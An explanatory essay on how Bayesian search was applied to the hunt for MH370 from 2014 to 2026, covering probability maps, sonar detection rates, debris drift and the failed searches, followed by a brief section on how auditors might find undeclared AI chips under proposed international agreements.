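The ATSB had reviewed earlier accidents, including losses of control, glides and flights with unresponsive crews. In simulator studies, uncontrolled descents usually ended within 15 nautical miles of where they began. On the ATSB's advice, Davey and colleagues gave equal probability to every place within 15 nautical miles of each simulated aircraft's final position. Beyond that distance, the probability fell along a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 30 nautical miles.

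This assumption leaves a lot of probability far from the arc, because rings farther from the centre have larger areas. A strip 93 kilometres wide and centred on the arc, the same width as the priority area, would contain only about half of the probability, or perhaps 60% if the curve falls off a little faster than the description suggests. In his lecture, Stone summarises the Australian method differently, putting the crash within 20 nautical miles of the aircraft's position at 00:19, and usually within 10. Under his description, the strip would contain almost all of the probability.

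No measurement from MH370 had tested either version. A descent changes the recorded frequency, so the 00:19 value might have helped, but Davey and colleagues excluded it because they considered the terminal's frequency unreliable just after a restart. The descent assumption therefore came from simulators, other accidents and expert judgement. Davey and colleagues say that the search area might need to grow if the assumption was wrong.

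They also mention that the aircraft could have glided about 100 nautical miles if somebody had been flying it. Allowing for that on both sides of the arc would have widened the 650-kilometre-long priority area to about 370 kilometres and quadrupled its size to roughly 240,000 square kilometres.

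## 2014–2017: the MH370 sonar search and the decision to stop

Between October 2014 and January 2017, ships working for Australia, Malaysia and China searched about 120,000 square kilometres of seabed along the seventh arc without finding MH370. This was seven times the area of the Air France circle.

### How the search area grew

When the ATSB invited bids in June 2014, it planned to search 60,000 square kilometres. A better model of the signal's frequency then moved the most likely crash site, according to its final report, *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017). By the time the first ship started work on 6 October, the search area was 1,000 kilometres farther south along the arc.

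The three governments doubled the search area in April 2015, which let the ATSB widen the search and extend it south. That November, Davey and colleagues completed a map that estimated the aircraft was ten times as likely to have crossed the arc near 38°S as near 36°S. The ATSB therefore concentrated on the latitudes between 36°S and 39.5°S and searched up to about 40 nautical miles on either side of the arc. North of 36°S, the ships had covered a much narrower strip, reaching 10 to 21 nautical miles west of the arc and 12 to 17 east.

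This search order was sensible given the probability map at the time. But a failed search with a detection probability of 0.95 reduces a location's weight to a twentieth of what it was. An unsearched spot near 36°S would then be twice as likely as a searched one near 38°S at the same distance from the arc.

### Ships, sonars and cost

Most of the coverage came from sonar vehicles that ships towed just above the seabed at up to three knots. In water 4,000 metres deep, towing took as much as 9 kilometres of cable, and turning round at the end of a line could take 12 hours. The crews therefore followed long lines parallel to the arc, 1,700 metres apart. Each pass covered a strip 2,000 metres wide, so neighbouring strips overlapped by 300 metres.

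An uncrewed submersible surveyed the steep ground that the towed vehicles could not follow. Its batteries lasted about a day, and crews could launch and recover it efficiently only in the calmer months from December to March. Late in the search, a remotely operated vehicle with cameras inspected individual sonar contacts. It also retrieved a towed sonar that had broken away from its cable.

The search area was about five days' sailing from port. Bad weather took up about 10% of towing time. On one voyage in late 2015, two medical evacuations left only eight days for searching.

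The three governments spent A$198 million, including A$170 million on the search itself and A$20 million on mapping the seabed beforehand. Malaysia provided 58% of the money, Australia 32% and China 10%. The total excludes the cost of a search ship that Malaysia paid for separately.

### How well the sonar would have detected the wreck

The ATSB required a sonar that could detect an object of two cubic metres, about the size of one of the aircraft's engines without its cowling. To test the sonars, the main contractor, Fugro, laid five steel objects on the seabed off Perth, the smallest 1.3 metres across. Every sonar had to detect them before its ship left for the search area, and again after major repairs. The towed sonars detected them reliably out to 1,000 metres on either side. Between 1,000 and 1,100 metres the results were intermittent, so the ATSB did not count that band as searched.

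The ATSB measured the debris of earlier crashes and concluded that the wreckage of a Boeing 777 would cover at least 100 by 100 metres, and very probably more than 200 by 200. That makes it a bigger target than a single engine.

A shipwreck found during the search provided a more realistic test. Its debris covered 300 by 250 metres and was mostly less than 25 centimetres high. This type of sonar detects very little directly beneath it, so a crew tested that weakness by towing one straight over the wreck four times. The wreck was still detectable from 200 metres above. The ATSB therefore stopped counting many of the long, narrow strips beneath the vehicles as gaps. It continued to count strips over rough ground, because the seabed around the shipwreck was fairly smooth.

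The ATSB then gave each kind of coverage a confidence of detection, the probability that a wreck lying there would be detected. The shares below are for the most thoroughly searched zone, between 36°S and 39.3°S, in November 2016. They count only difficult areas and gaps larger than 200 by 200 metres.

| Kind of coverage | Share of the zone | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good sonar data | 98.8% | More than 95% |
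| Data over ground that could hide debris, such as rock fields | 1.0% | 50% to 90%, nominally 70% |
| No usable data | 0.2% | 0 |

If analysts had a 95% chance of spotting the wreck in good data, the average chance of detection over the zone is 94.6%. Rough ground and gaps lower the average by less than half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether analysts could have missed the wreck in good data. Coverage was somewhat worse outside the zone, where a single pass by a towed vehicle left about 2% of the seabed without data, and not all of those gaps were surveyed again.

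### What the 95% rests on

The analysts marked 661 contacts. They classed 618 as unlikely to be related to the aircraft, 41 as possibly related and two as needing immediate investigation. Those two were a shipwreck and a field of rocks. Closer inspection ruled out 82 contacts, and analysts dismissed the other 579 based on the original sonar images. The search found four shipwrecks, which shows that the sonar and the analysts could detect man-made wreckage. These finds do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many shipwrecks were missed.

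The test objects do not establish the 95% detection rate either. Showing by trials alone that a system detects at least 95% of targets would take about 60 independent successes in a row. The 95% figure is therefore a judgement, though it may well be a cautious one, since a debris field contains many objects to detect.

Several groups reviewed the images: the crews, the contractor's staff in Perth, the ATSB in Canberra and independent experts in the United States. This guards well against one tired analyst's mistakes but less well against a shared failure, because everybody was looking at the same data and expecting a similar debris field. Re-surveying with a different vehicle is a better safeguard, and the searchers had done this for about half of the difficult ground by the end.

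Still, this null result is much more trustworthy than the one from the Air France beacon search, because a wreck keeps reflecting sound even if both beacons have stopped transmitting.

### Debris as a likelihood

The piece of wing found on Réunion on 29 July 2015 was a flaperon, a kind of control surface. By October 2017, investigators had judged 18 pieces from the western Indian Ocean to be very likely or almost certainly from the aircraft, and two more to be probably from it.

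In *The search for MH370 and ocean surface drift*, Griffin, Oke and Jones (2016) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, released simulated debris from many points along the arc and followed it forwards. Simulating the flaperon's drift backwards for 508 days would have been far too imprecise, because a steady error of one centimetre per second in its speed would shift its starting point by about 440 kilometres.

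Their approach makes the debris a likelihood, as Stone and colleagues later recommended for the Air France drift. If L(j) is the chance of the observed pattern of finds after a crash at site j, the map becomes

new probability of j ∝ p(j) × (1 − d(j)) × L(j)

where p(j) is the prior from the satellite data and d(j) is the sonar's detection probability. The pattern includes the places where nobody found debris. Between March 2014 and April 2015, volunteers carried out 387 clean-ups on the beaches of Western Australia and collected more than 17 tonnes of rubbish, none of it confirmed as coming from MH370.

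To estimate how the wind moves floating wreckage, the CSIRO team put replicas of three recovered parts in the sea beside drifting buoys. Oceanographers already knew how fast such buoys cross the Indian Ocean. Griffin, Oke and Jones (2017), in *The search for MH370 and ocean surface drift – Part II*, repeated the tests with a real flaperon, cut down to match the one from Réunion. The flaperon moved about 10 centimetres per second faster than the buoys and, on average, 16 degrees to the left of their course.

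With these corrections, the simulations matched the flaperon's arrival much better. Earlier simulations had mostly sent it north of Réunion, and too late. Now July 2015 was close to the most likely arrival time for every crash site between 40°S and 30.5°S. The flaperon therefore fitted the whole searched stretch of the arc about equally well and did little to narrow down the crash site.

The other observations were more informative. The aerial search of March and April 2014 would probably have spotted debris from north of 32°S, and that debris would probably have reached Africa before December 2015, when the first pieces turned up there. Debris from south of 39°S would more likely have come ashore in Australia. A crash site near 35°S best fitted all the evidence, because currents there would have carried the debris about 500 kilometres north-west, away from both Australia and the search aircraft.

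The invented numbers below show how the likelihoods combine.

| Observation | Crash far to the south | Crash near 35°S | Crash far to the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaperon reaches Réunion (relative chance) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody finds debris in Australia | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Search aircraft see nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| No debris in Africa before December 2015 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

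In this example, 35°S is twelve times as likely as the northern site. Much of that ratio depends on trusting the aerial search, which began ten days after the crash. The Air France analysts gave their own surface search a 70% chance of having been useless. The same discount here would raise 0.2 to 0.76 and cut the ratio to about three. The simulations also rely on one ocean model, so an error in its currents could distort several rows at once. Griffin later accepted that finer models might lead to different conclusions, according to AirlineRatings' *MH370 unlikely to be north or south of existing search area*.

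### The flaps and the final descent

The drift results were about position along the arc. Other new evidence was about how far from the arc the aircraft had come down.

Six weeks before MH370 disappeared, its captain had used his home simulator to fly a route up the Strait of Malacca and then into the southern Indian Ocean, where the simulated aircraft ran out of fuel. The route was longer than MH370's fuel allowed and did not fit the satellite data, but it was similar enough for the ATSB to seriously consider whether somebody had glided or ditched the aircraft. Either could have put the wreck far outside the strip the ships were searching.

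In June 2016 part of a wing flap turned up on an island off Tanzania. The ATSB concluded that the flap had probably been retracted when it broke off, whereas a pilot following Boeing's ditching procedure would have extended it. Pieces from inside the cabin also suggested a violent impact.

Australian defence scientists then analysed the signal frequencies from 00:19, which Davey and colleagues had left out of their map as unreliable. They concluded that the aircraft was descending at between 2,900 and 15,200 feet per minute when it crossed the arc, and at between 13,800 and 25,300 feet per minute eight seconds later. Gliding for maximum distance, it would have descended at about 2,500 to 3,000 feet per minute.

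These figures assume that the satellite terminal was still receiving valid speed and direction data from the aircraft. The frequencies are the main evidence against a long glide, because a pilot gliding without engines might have left the flaps retracted. New simulations of an uncontrolled descent agreed with the frequencies and put the crash within 15 nautical miles of the arc. The ATSB and its advisers reduced the search width to 25 nautical miles on each side of the arc.

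### The First Principles Review

When the sonar search of the 120,000 square kilometres was nearly finished, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau met with experts in Canberra from 2 to 4 November 2016. They came from Boeing, the satellite company Inmarsat, CSIRO, several accident investigation agencies and other organisations. The ATSB published their conclusions on 20 December as the First Principles Review.

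The experts had a high degree of confidence that the aircraft was not in the area already searched. Their figure of more than 95% was a detection probability, the chance that the search would have found the aircraft if it was there. Some of the press misread it, including Rediff's *After 2 years, experts say they were probably looking for MH370 at wrong place* (2016), which reported a likelihood of more than 95% that the aircraft was not there. That likelihood also depends on the prior probability that the aircraft was in the area. The ATSB says that the searched area covered more than 85% of the highest-probability flight paths. If the area had held 85% of the prior probability, a null result at a detection probability of 0.95 would leave a 22% chance that the aircraft was there.

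The experts also used the null result to update the probabilities of the five autopilot modes. Based on the satellite data, they had favoured two modes, a constant true track and a route between waypoints. These mostly led to the southern end of the arc, which the ships had searched thoroughly, so the other three modes, which led farther north, became more probable. In the Scorpion calculation, a failed search likewise changed the weights of the scenarios.

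Experienced Boeing 777 pilots told the meeting that crews usually fly between waypoints or on a constant magnetic heading. The search had nearly ruled out the waypoint paths, so this advice made the northern area more likely. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in, so using the advice late was legitimate. But the experts could have asked for it in 2014, and people can easily find reasons for the remaining options once the leading ones have failed.

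After the sonar search, the updated probability map had two peaks, one north and one south of the best-searched zone. The drift evidence nearly eliminated the southern peak. The experts recommended searching about 25,000 square kilometres between roughly 33°S and 36°S, mostly on either side of the narrow strip that ships had covered in 2014 and 2015. The old width of 40 nautical miles would have made these unsearched areas more than twice as wide.

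The review concluded that finishing the search of this area would "exhaust all prospective areas" for the wreck. That conclusion left very little probability for locations outside the map, even though the experts had changed their assumptions several times.

### The suspension

On 22 July 2016 the ministers agreed to suspend the search at 120,000 square kilometres unless credible new evidence identified a specific location for the aircraft. When the experts later named an area of 25,000 square kilometres, Australia's transport minister, Darren Chester, told AirlineRatings that their report "does not give a specific location".

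The last ship spent part of its final weeks searching west of the arc between 34.7°S and 36.1°S, partly within the latitudes the experts recommended. It left on 17 January 2017, and the three governments announced the suspension the same day. A day later, Australia had still not ruled out a future search (Fortune, *Australia Says It's Not Ruling Out a Future Search*, 2017).

A group representing the passengers' families called stopping at this stage "nothing short of irresponsible", according to Malay Mail (2017). The group thought the governments were showing a lack of faith in the experts they had assembled. Creedy (2017), in *MH370 search ends with a tripartite whimper*, likewise wrote that the governments had ignored their experts' recommendations. But a critic of the search quoted by The New Daily (2016) doubted that anybody could still recover bodies or flight recorders after years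 in deep water, and asked what the search was for.

The critic was too pessimistic about the recorders. Air France 447's recorders had survived almost two years on the seabed, although MH370's had been underwater for nearly three.

Chester's objection seems weak as a point about evidence, because a probability map almost never gives a specific location. The BEA had only a map in early 2011 and would have failed the same test, and a null result can never pass it.

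### Believing the null result and continuing the search

Whether to continue searching depends on the probability that the aircraft was in the area already searched, the cost of another search, and the value of finding the aircraft.

The table below gives a rough calculation. It starts with an 85% probability that the aircraft was in the searched area, and assumes 10% for the recommended area and 5% for everywhere else. The last column also assumes that the debris finds were three times as likely if the aircraft crashed in the recommended area as if it crashed in either of the others.

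| | Before the sonar search | After it fails (detection probability 0.95) | After the drift evidence too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched area | 85% | 22% | 11% |
| Recommended area | 10% | 52% | 76% |
| Everywhere else | 5% | 26% | 13% |

These numbers made it reasonable to believe, but not certain, that the aircraft was outside the searched area. That belief is sensitive to the sonar's reliability. With a detection probability of 0.8, the probability that the aircraft was in the searched area would be 53% after the sonar search and 33% after the drift evidence.

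The case for continuing was stronger than the governments' decision suggests. At the average cost of the earlier work, searching the recommended 25,000 square kilometres would have cost about A$35 million, or somewhat more including the separately funded Malaysian ship. If the ATSB's 85% and 95% figures are right, the first search had about an 81% chance of success. The recommended area was about a fifth as large, so searching it would have been equally good value with about a 17% chance of success. In the table, its chance of success is 49% before the drift evidence and 73% after it.

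Ministers still had reason to discount the experts' confidence. In two and a half years, the ATSB had moved the priority area 1,000 kilometres south, then extended it farther south, and now wanted to go back north. A government might also decide that it would not have funded the first search at that price if it had known the outcome. These are reasonable arguments about how much to spend, but they do not show that the new area was a poor place to look.

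Early in 2017, after the ships had left, the French defence ministry gave the ATSB four satellite images of sea that no search aircraft had covered. They were taken on 23 March 2014, two weeks after the crash. Analysts at Geoscience Australia, a government agency, judged that 12 objects in the images were probably man-made and another 28 possibly were. In August CSIRO traced the objects' drift back over those two weeks and estimated that the most likely crash site was 35.6°S, 92.8°E.

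The ATSB called the agreement with its other analyses compelling. Drift is far easier to trace back over two weeks than over 508 days, so if the objects came from MH370, this was the most precise position anyone had produced. But the images were not sharp enough to show whether the objects came from the aircraft. As with the bent metal near Scorpion, the strength of this evidence depends on how much rubbish a similar image of ordinary ocean would show.

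## 2018–2026: the private MH370 searches and what could explain their failure

In January 2018 Malaysia reached an agreement with Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company based in the United States and Britain, to search the area that the experts had recommended in 2016. Malaysia would pay only if the company found the aircraft.

### The search of 2018

The agreement dates from 10 January, according to *MH370 Operational Search Update #9* (2018), one of the Malaysian government's weekly reports. Ocean Infinity's ship, Seabed Constructor, had left South Africa a week earlier. Marine Technology News' *MH370 Search Comes to a Close* gives the fee as up to $70 million if the ship found the aircraft within 90 days. Seabed Constructor carried eight uncrewed submersibles that could dive to 6,000 metres and work for about 48 hours at a time. All eight could run separate missions at once, and they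 had no long cable to turn at the end of each line. Ocean Infinity's *Update on search for Malaysian Airlines Flight MH370* (2018) gives a best rate of 1,300 square kilometres a day.

Ocean Infinity had not found the aircraft when the search ended on 29 May 2018. In a little over three months of work, it had covered far more than the 25,000 square kilometres it set out to search, and almost as much seabed as the earlier ships had covered in two and a half years.

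The submersibles followed the seventh arc from 36°S to 24.7°S, reaching about 32 nautical miles from it on the southeastern side and 25 on the northwestern side, according to *The Search for MH370 Continues into 2026* (2026), a post by independent investigator Victor Iannello on his blog, Radiant Physics. In *The Seventh Arc*, the ATSB judged that the aircraft was unlikely to be more than 25 nautical miles east of the arc or 27.5 west. The search therefore covered nearly the whole width that the ATSB thought plausible along this stretch.

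Sources differ on how much seabed Ocean Infinity searched in 2018. The company first reported more than 112,000 square kilometres, and Iannello's corrected figure is 128,000. The larger figure fits better with the company's later total of more than 140,000 for all its searches, since those after 2018 were small. ATSB's *MH370 search overview* gives the total area searched by May 2018, including the governments' search, as close to 200,000 square kilometres. That is less than the sum of the two searches' areas, so they presumably overlapped.

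### The contract of March 2025

In March 2024, the company offered to search again. Radiant Physics' *Update on the Search for MH370* (2025) reports that the company proposed to cover the arc from about 33°S to 36°S, out to 45 nautical miles on either side, and to fill in places where earlier data were poor or missing. On 25 March 2025, Malaysia signed a new agreement for a search of 15,000 square kilometres. The fee was again $70 million, payable only if the company found the wreckage.

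Malay Mail reports that Malaysia's Air Accident Investigation Bureau counts 28 days of searching under this contract, from 25 to 28 March 2025 and from 31 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. In that time the ship surveyed about 7,571 square kilometres, half of the contract area, and found nothing that confirmed the wreck's location. *Ocean Infinity resumes search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370* (Heuer, 2026) describes a 22-day search that ended in April 2025. The company had also surveyed part of the wider area before it signed the contract, which probably explains the difference.

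Progress was much slower than in 2018, at about 270 square kilometres a day. The ship had three submersibles instead of eight, and bad weather interrupted the work. The seabed was also difficult, with rough terrain at depths of 1,100 to 4,000 metres (The Maritime Executive, *Ocean Infinity Launches New Search for Lost Flight MH370*, 2025).

Ocean Infinity's chief executive, Oliver Plunkett, said in *Conclusion of the search for Malaysian Airlines flight MH370* (2026) that "we can say with confidence that it isn't where we looked".

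In June 2026 Malaysia extended the agreement to 30 June 2027 so that the company could search the remaining 7,428.54 square kilometres. The transport minister, Anthony Loke, said the company first had to send its equipment to other commercial work. He also gave a window from November 2026 to April 2027, which was probably the period when the ships would return to the search. His words in The Star's *Malaysia extends MH370 wreckage search* (2026) tie the window to the calm season in the search area. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026), read it the same way, but Latiff (2026), writing for Reuters, took it as the period when the ships would be away.

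On 17 October, an independent reference site cautioned in *Malaysia extends MH370 search agreement* (2026) that a planned search window does not mean a vessel is already surveying. Nobody had announced a find by early November 2026.

The company earns the fee only if it succeeds, so the size of the fee gives a rough idea of how good it thought its chances were. At the average cost of the search that ended in 2017, searching 15,000 square kilometres would have cost about A$21 million. The fee is worth roughly A$100 million, so the company would make money on average if its chance of success was above about one in five. The company has not published its costs, which may well be lower with newer equipment, and it may also value the publicity.

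The arrangement has a drawback for the families, since a company that earns nothing from searching has to put paying customers first. In March 2026 a group representing the families noted that the vessel had left for other work and was unlikely to return before the southern winter. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the group asked Malaysia to grant any extension and, if this search fails, to consider similar terms for other companies.

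### A wreck missed in searched ground

One possible explanation is that a search ship passed over the wreck without detecting it. Sonar covers steep ground badly because a slope or ridge can hide whatever lies behind it. Simon Maskell, a University of Liverpool professor and former adviser to Ocean Infinity, says the mountains and chasms of this seabed make it hard to scan, according to Al Bayan's *بعد 12 عاماً من اختفائها.. هل اقترب حل لغز الطائرة الماليزية؟*.

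In February 2023 Iannello recommended searching a steep slope 27 kilometres from the arc. The towed sonar had not scanned it, and the submersibles used in 2018 appeared to have scanned only part of it. Changing Times' *Ocean Infinity resumes its search for MH370* reports that one of the first places searched in 2025 was an area that he and his colleague Bobby Ulich had said needed searching again. Iannello inferred from the ship's track that the submersibles covered the slope, but he did not know exactly which ground they scanned.

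The debris field might also be smaller than the searchers expected. Iannello thinks that the debris from MH370 most closely resembles that of SilkAir Flight 185, which left a main debris field of about 60 by 80 metres. The ATSB had expected a field of at least 100 by 100 metres. Its coverage figures for the most thoroughly searched zone left out gaps smaller than 200 by 200 metres, so a field the size of SilkAir's could lie inside one of them. But SilkAir's aircraft was a much smaller Boeing 737 that hit a shallow river, and wreckage from a Boeing 777 would spread out as it sank through thousands of metres of water.

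Searching the gaps is worthwhile because they cover a small area near the best estimates of the crash site, but doing so cannot test whether an analyst misread a clear image.

### Farther from the arc

If the aircraft was not close to the arc, somebody may have been flying it. In June 2023 Ulich and Iannello published a search recommendation that allowed for a glide of 70 nautical miles after the fuel ran out. CAPTION, another independent group, recommended a zone centred on 35.7°S, 93°E. The group reports on its website that the 2025–2026 search has scanned that zone without finding anything significant.

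The main evidence against a glide is still the steep descent rates that *MH370 Burst Frequency Offset Analysis and Implications on Descent Rate at End-of-Flight* (2017) estimates from the signal frequencies at 00:19.

A glide also conflicts with some of the reasoning used to choose the latitude. In 2020 Ulich, Iannello, Richard Godfrey and Andrew Banks combined the satellite data with radar, fuel consumption, weather, drift and the results of the aerial search. They calculated that the aircraft crossed the arc at about 34.23°S, 93.78°E, assuming that no pilot touched the controls after 19:41. Their fuel model implies that the air supply to the cabin had been off for hours, because the aircraft could not otherwise have stayed up until 00:11. The cabin would have lost pressure, and nobody would have been alive to glide the aircraft. Paul Smithson, a commenter on Iannello's blog who does his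 own analyses, called it "baffling" that anyone would give priority to an area reachable only by gliding.

Iannello accepts that the two ideas conflict, and wrote that a pilot's intervention would mean the fuel model was wrong. When another commenter asked several people for their probabilities, he put 70% on the aircraft being out of fuel and in unpowered flight when it reached the arc. Smithson answered 100%, and a commenter who believes that a pilot flew the aircraft to the end answered zero. All of them had access to much the same evidence, and a search that finds nothing cannot change a probability of 0% or 100%.

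### Farther along the arc

Iannello takes the failure to find debris near the arc as evidence that the wreck is farther from it, while Smithson thinks the failure shows that the searchers chose the wrong stretch of arc.

Smithson favours the stretch between 39.5°S and 40°S, which he says nobody has searched. In his analysis, the timing of the satellite signals alone fits best at 39°S to 39.5°S, while the frequencies fit best near 37°S. He argues that the official map peaked at 38°S because it was fitted to both, and that the timing should be trusted more. His proposal would be cheap to test. Half a degree of latitude is 56 kilometres and the arc runs diagonally, so a strip as wide as the ATSB's would cover 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, about as much as the unfinished part of Ocean Infinity's contract.

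The lack of debris in Australia counts against Smithson's proposed area. He acknowledges that the area fits the usual interpretations of the drift, frequency and fuel data less well, but argues that those interpretations may be wrong. That is possible, but all three kinds of evidence would have to be misleading in the same direction.

Others place the crash farther north. Antena 3's *Acum 12 ani, avionul MH370 a dispărut fără urmă* reports that a drift study by the University of Western Australia put it between 28.3°S and 33.2°S. *Markov-chain-inspired search for MH370* (2019) also uses where and when debris came ashore, and follows the debris only forwards in time from possible crash sites on the arc. Ocean Infinity's 2018 search covered the ground near the arc throughout the University of Western Australia's range. If that range is right, either the submersibles missed the wreck or it lies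 well away from the arc, and a drift study cannot settle which.

### Christmas Island, hydrophones and radio signals

Some proposals reject the official map. *How to find MH370?* (2018) puts the crash near Christmas Island, at 13.42°S, 106.66°E, and estimates a 98% probability of finding the aircraft within 10 kilometres of that point. It gives a renewed search of the official area about a 1% chance of success. The site is far outside the 20°S to 40°S part of the arc that the ATSB considers possible given the satellite data and the aircraft's performance.

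The precision claimed in *How to find MH370?* is hard to believe, even by the paper's own calculations. Part of its argument uses sound recorded by the hydrophone station HA01. While the paper was being finished, Kadri and colleagues published a method that uses recordings from a single station to estimate how far away an object hit the water, and their time axis for HA01 differed by two minutes from an earlier one. *How to find MH370?* calculates that the two-minute difference changes one of its distances by roughly 11 kilometres, which is more than the radius of the circle to which it assigns 98% of the probability.

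Kadri's method could be useful if the sound came from the aircraft. Critics usually object that the ocean is full of other sounds, from earthquakes to cracking ice, and that nobody can tell from a recording which one was a crash.

Richard Godfrey, who worked on the 2020 reanalysis, has proposed tracing the aircraft's route from the logs of amateur radio stations that exchange very weak signals around the world. He argues that an aircraft crossing the path between two stations disturbs the signal, so unusual readings along many paths can show where it flew. Critics object that the reflection from an airliner thousands of kilometres from either station would be far too weak to detect, and that the upper atmosphere changes the signal all the time. An analyst with thousands of logged signals to choose from could find disturbances along almost any route.

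Analysts could test both kinds of proposal fairly, as Davey and colleagues did with their satellite method. They could try the radio method on ordinary airliners whose routes they didn't know, and the hydrophone method on known impacts in the sea. A method that passed would be worth including among the scenarios.

### Three explanations and two failed searches

A simplified calculation shows how failed searches shift probability among these explanations. Suppose that, before any search, there is a 75% chance that the wreck is in the first area searched, a 20% chance that it is elsewhere on the map that the satellite model supports, and a 5% chance that the model is wrong and the wreck is off the map. The 5% is consistent with Iannello's January 2026 estimate of a 95% chance that the seventh arc is accurate to within 10 kilometres. He gave that estimate after the searches had failed, so he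 may have been more confident before them.

Each search has a detection probability of 0.95. The first finds nothing. The second covers 60% of the remaining area on the model's map, and the third, included only in the last column, covers the other 40%.

| | At the start | After the first null result | After the second | After a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First area searched | 75% | 13% | 22% | 38% |
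| Elsewhere on the model's map | 20% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Model wrong | 5% | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| SEP | 0% | 71% | 83% | 90% |

In the second search, for example, the middle group's weight of 0.20 is multiplied by 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.43, which leaves 0.086. The first area has 0.0375 left, and the wrong model still has its original 0.05. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.1735, gives the percentages.

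The explanation that began with the lowest probability becomes more likely after each failed search, because no search tests it. The second failure also raises the probability that searchers missed the wreck in the first area, from 13% to 22%. It provides no new information about that area, but it makes the wreck less likely to be in the second one.

After two searches, there is a 25% chance that the wreck lies in ground a ship has already covered, either in the first area or in the searched part of the remaining area. Plunkett's confidence that it is not where the company looked would be justified only if the detection probability were higher. At 0.99 for both searches, the chance falls to 6%.

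Two null results would have raised a 1% chance that the model was wrong to only 7%, and a 10% chance to 46%.

Searchers can know that the model is probably wrong without knowing where else to look. Suppose the unsearched part of the model's map covers 30,000 square kilometres, and that if the model is wrong, the wreck could be anywhere in Stone's wide area of 1.12 million square kilometres. After the second search, a square kilometre of that unsearched part would still be about 60 times as likely to hold the wreck as one in the wide area. After the third, a wrong model is the most likely explanation, but if the first search area covers 120,000 square kilometres, it would still be about seven times as good a place to search, per square kilometre, as the wide area. Searching it again makes sense only if the new sonar can detect what the old one missed.

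### Whether the method failed

Even if the analysts chose the right weights, as the figures above assume, the two searches would have failed about one time in six. One such failure is weak evidence against Bayesian search. Stone and colleagues had used the same method before the discovery of Air France 447, though on a much easier problem.

The update rule worked as it should in the MH370 search. After each null result, it moved probability to places that ships had not searched, and the ships went there. The inputs are much easier to fault. In 2016, experts identified an area that they thought would exhaust the prospects for finding the wreck if it were searched. In 2018, Ocean Infinity searched at least four times that area and found nothing. Either the ships missed the wreck or the experts had assigned too little probability to places outside their area.

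The assumption about how the flight ended is the most open to doubt, because no test flight had covered it and experienced analysts still give it probabilities from 0% to 100%. An error in the position of the arc seems less likely, because the timing measurements worked on flights with known positions. The assumed latitude is less doubtful than the ending but more doubtful than the arc. The places proposed by the 2020 reanalysis and by CAPTION have now been searched, which is evidence against both proposals, though somewhat weaker evidence where the seabed is steep.

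Too little searching is a weaker explanation for the failure than it was in 2017. The governments had stopped by then with a promising area unsearched, whereas by 2026 the width most consistent with an uncontrolled descent had been covered along most of the arc. Some searching remains, including half of the 2025 contract and the far southern stretch that Smithson favours, so it is fair to call the search unfinished. But anyone who says so should also say which result would change their mind, because if the map is extended after every null result, no search can show that it is wrong.

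### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Finding the wreck would settle most of the argument about why the searches failed. If it were on a slope inside the searched strip, the sonar or the people reading its data must have missed it. A wreck at 39.8°S would mean the flight analysts had misjudged the route south, and one 60 nautical miles from the arc would mean somebody had glided the aircraft or the descent rates were wrong. A wreck near Christmas Island would mean the satellite analysis was wrong.

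Some tests do not require finding the aircraft. Ocean Infinity could put test objects on steep seabed like that near the arc and measure how often its submersibles detect them. Different analysts could also re-examine a sample of the old sonar images, some with simulated debris fields added without the analysts' knowledge. Either test would replace the assumed detection probability of 0.95 with a measurement. If the true probability on steep seabed is 0.7, the case for searching it again becomes much stronger. If it is 0.99, the searchers could turn to explanations that place the aircraft outside the searched area.

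Engineers could also test the evidence about the descent by restarting the same type of satellite terminal during steep descents and checking whether its frequencies behave as the 2017 analysis assumed. If they do not, the main evidence against a glide disappears, and the wreckage could plausibly lie in a much wider strip.

Iannello and CAPTION both track the search from the ship's movements, which show where it launched and recovered submersibles but not which parts of the seabed they scanned or how well. If the searchers published a map of detection probabilities across the seabed, independent analysts could update their own scenarios after every null result.

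## 2023–2026: how a search for undeclared AI compute would work

Undeclared compute means AI chips or data centres that a state or company had to report but did not. The duty to report would come from international agreements that so far exist only as proposals. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so outsiders could hope to check whether a limit on training was being kept. If two rival countries agreed on such a limit, each would worry that the other had not declared all its sites.

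*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early design for enforcing such a limit. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model being trained, and developers would keep records to prove to inspectors how they had produced it. Monitors would also track chips through the supply chain to stop anyone building up a large undeclared stock. The saved copies and training records are useful only for chips that inspectors know about, so finding hidden chips depends on monitoring the supply chain.

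In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set a separate goal of establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The plan assumes that a cheating government would use the rest to train a dangerous military AI. By the plan's calculations, that government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage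 this way. The number of hidden chips therefore limits how long the agreement can safely last.

### Accounting for chips

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors could count new chips as they leave the factory. They would have to use customer records to count older chips. They would then compare the number of chips made with the number they could find. If they found fewer, they would know how much compute was missing but not where it was.

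The method misses chips when somebody has falsified the records. For example, smugglers evade the US export controls that ban sales of the best AI chips to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute left no public trace.

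That fraction is a guess. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its model extrapolates from known cases, and the range is wide because nobody knows how many other cases there are.

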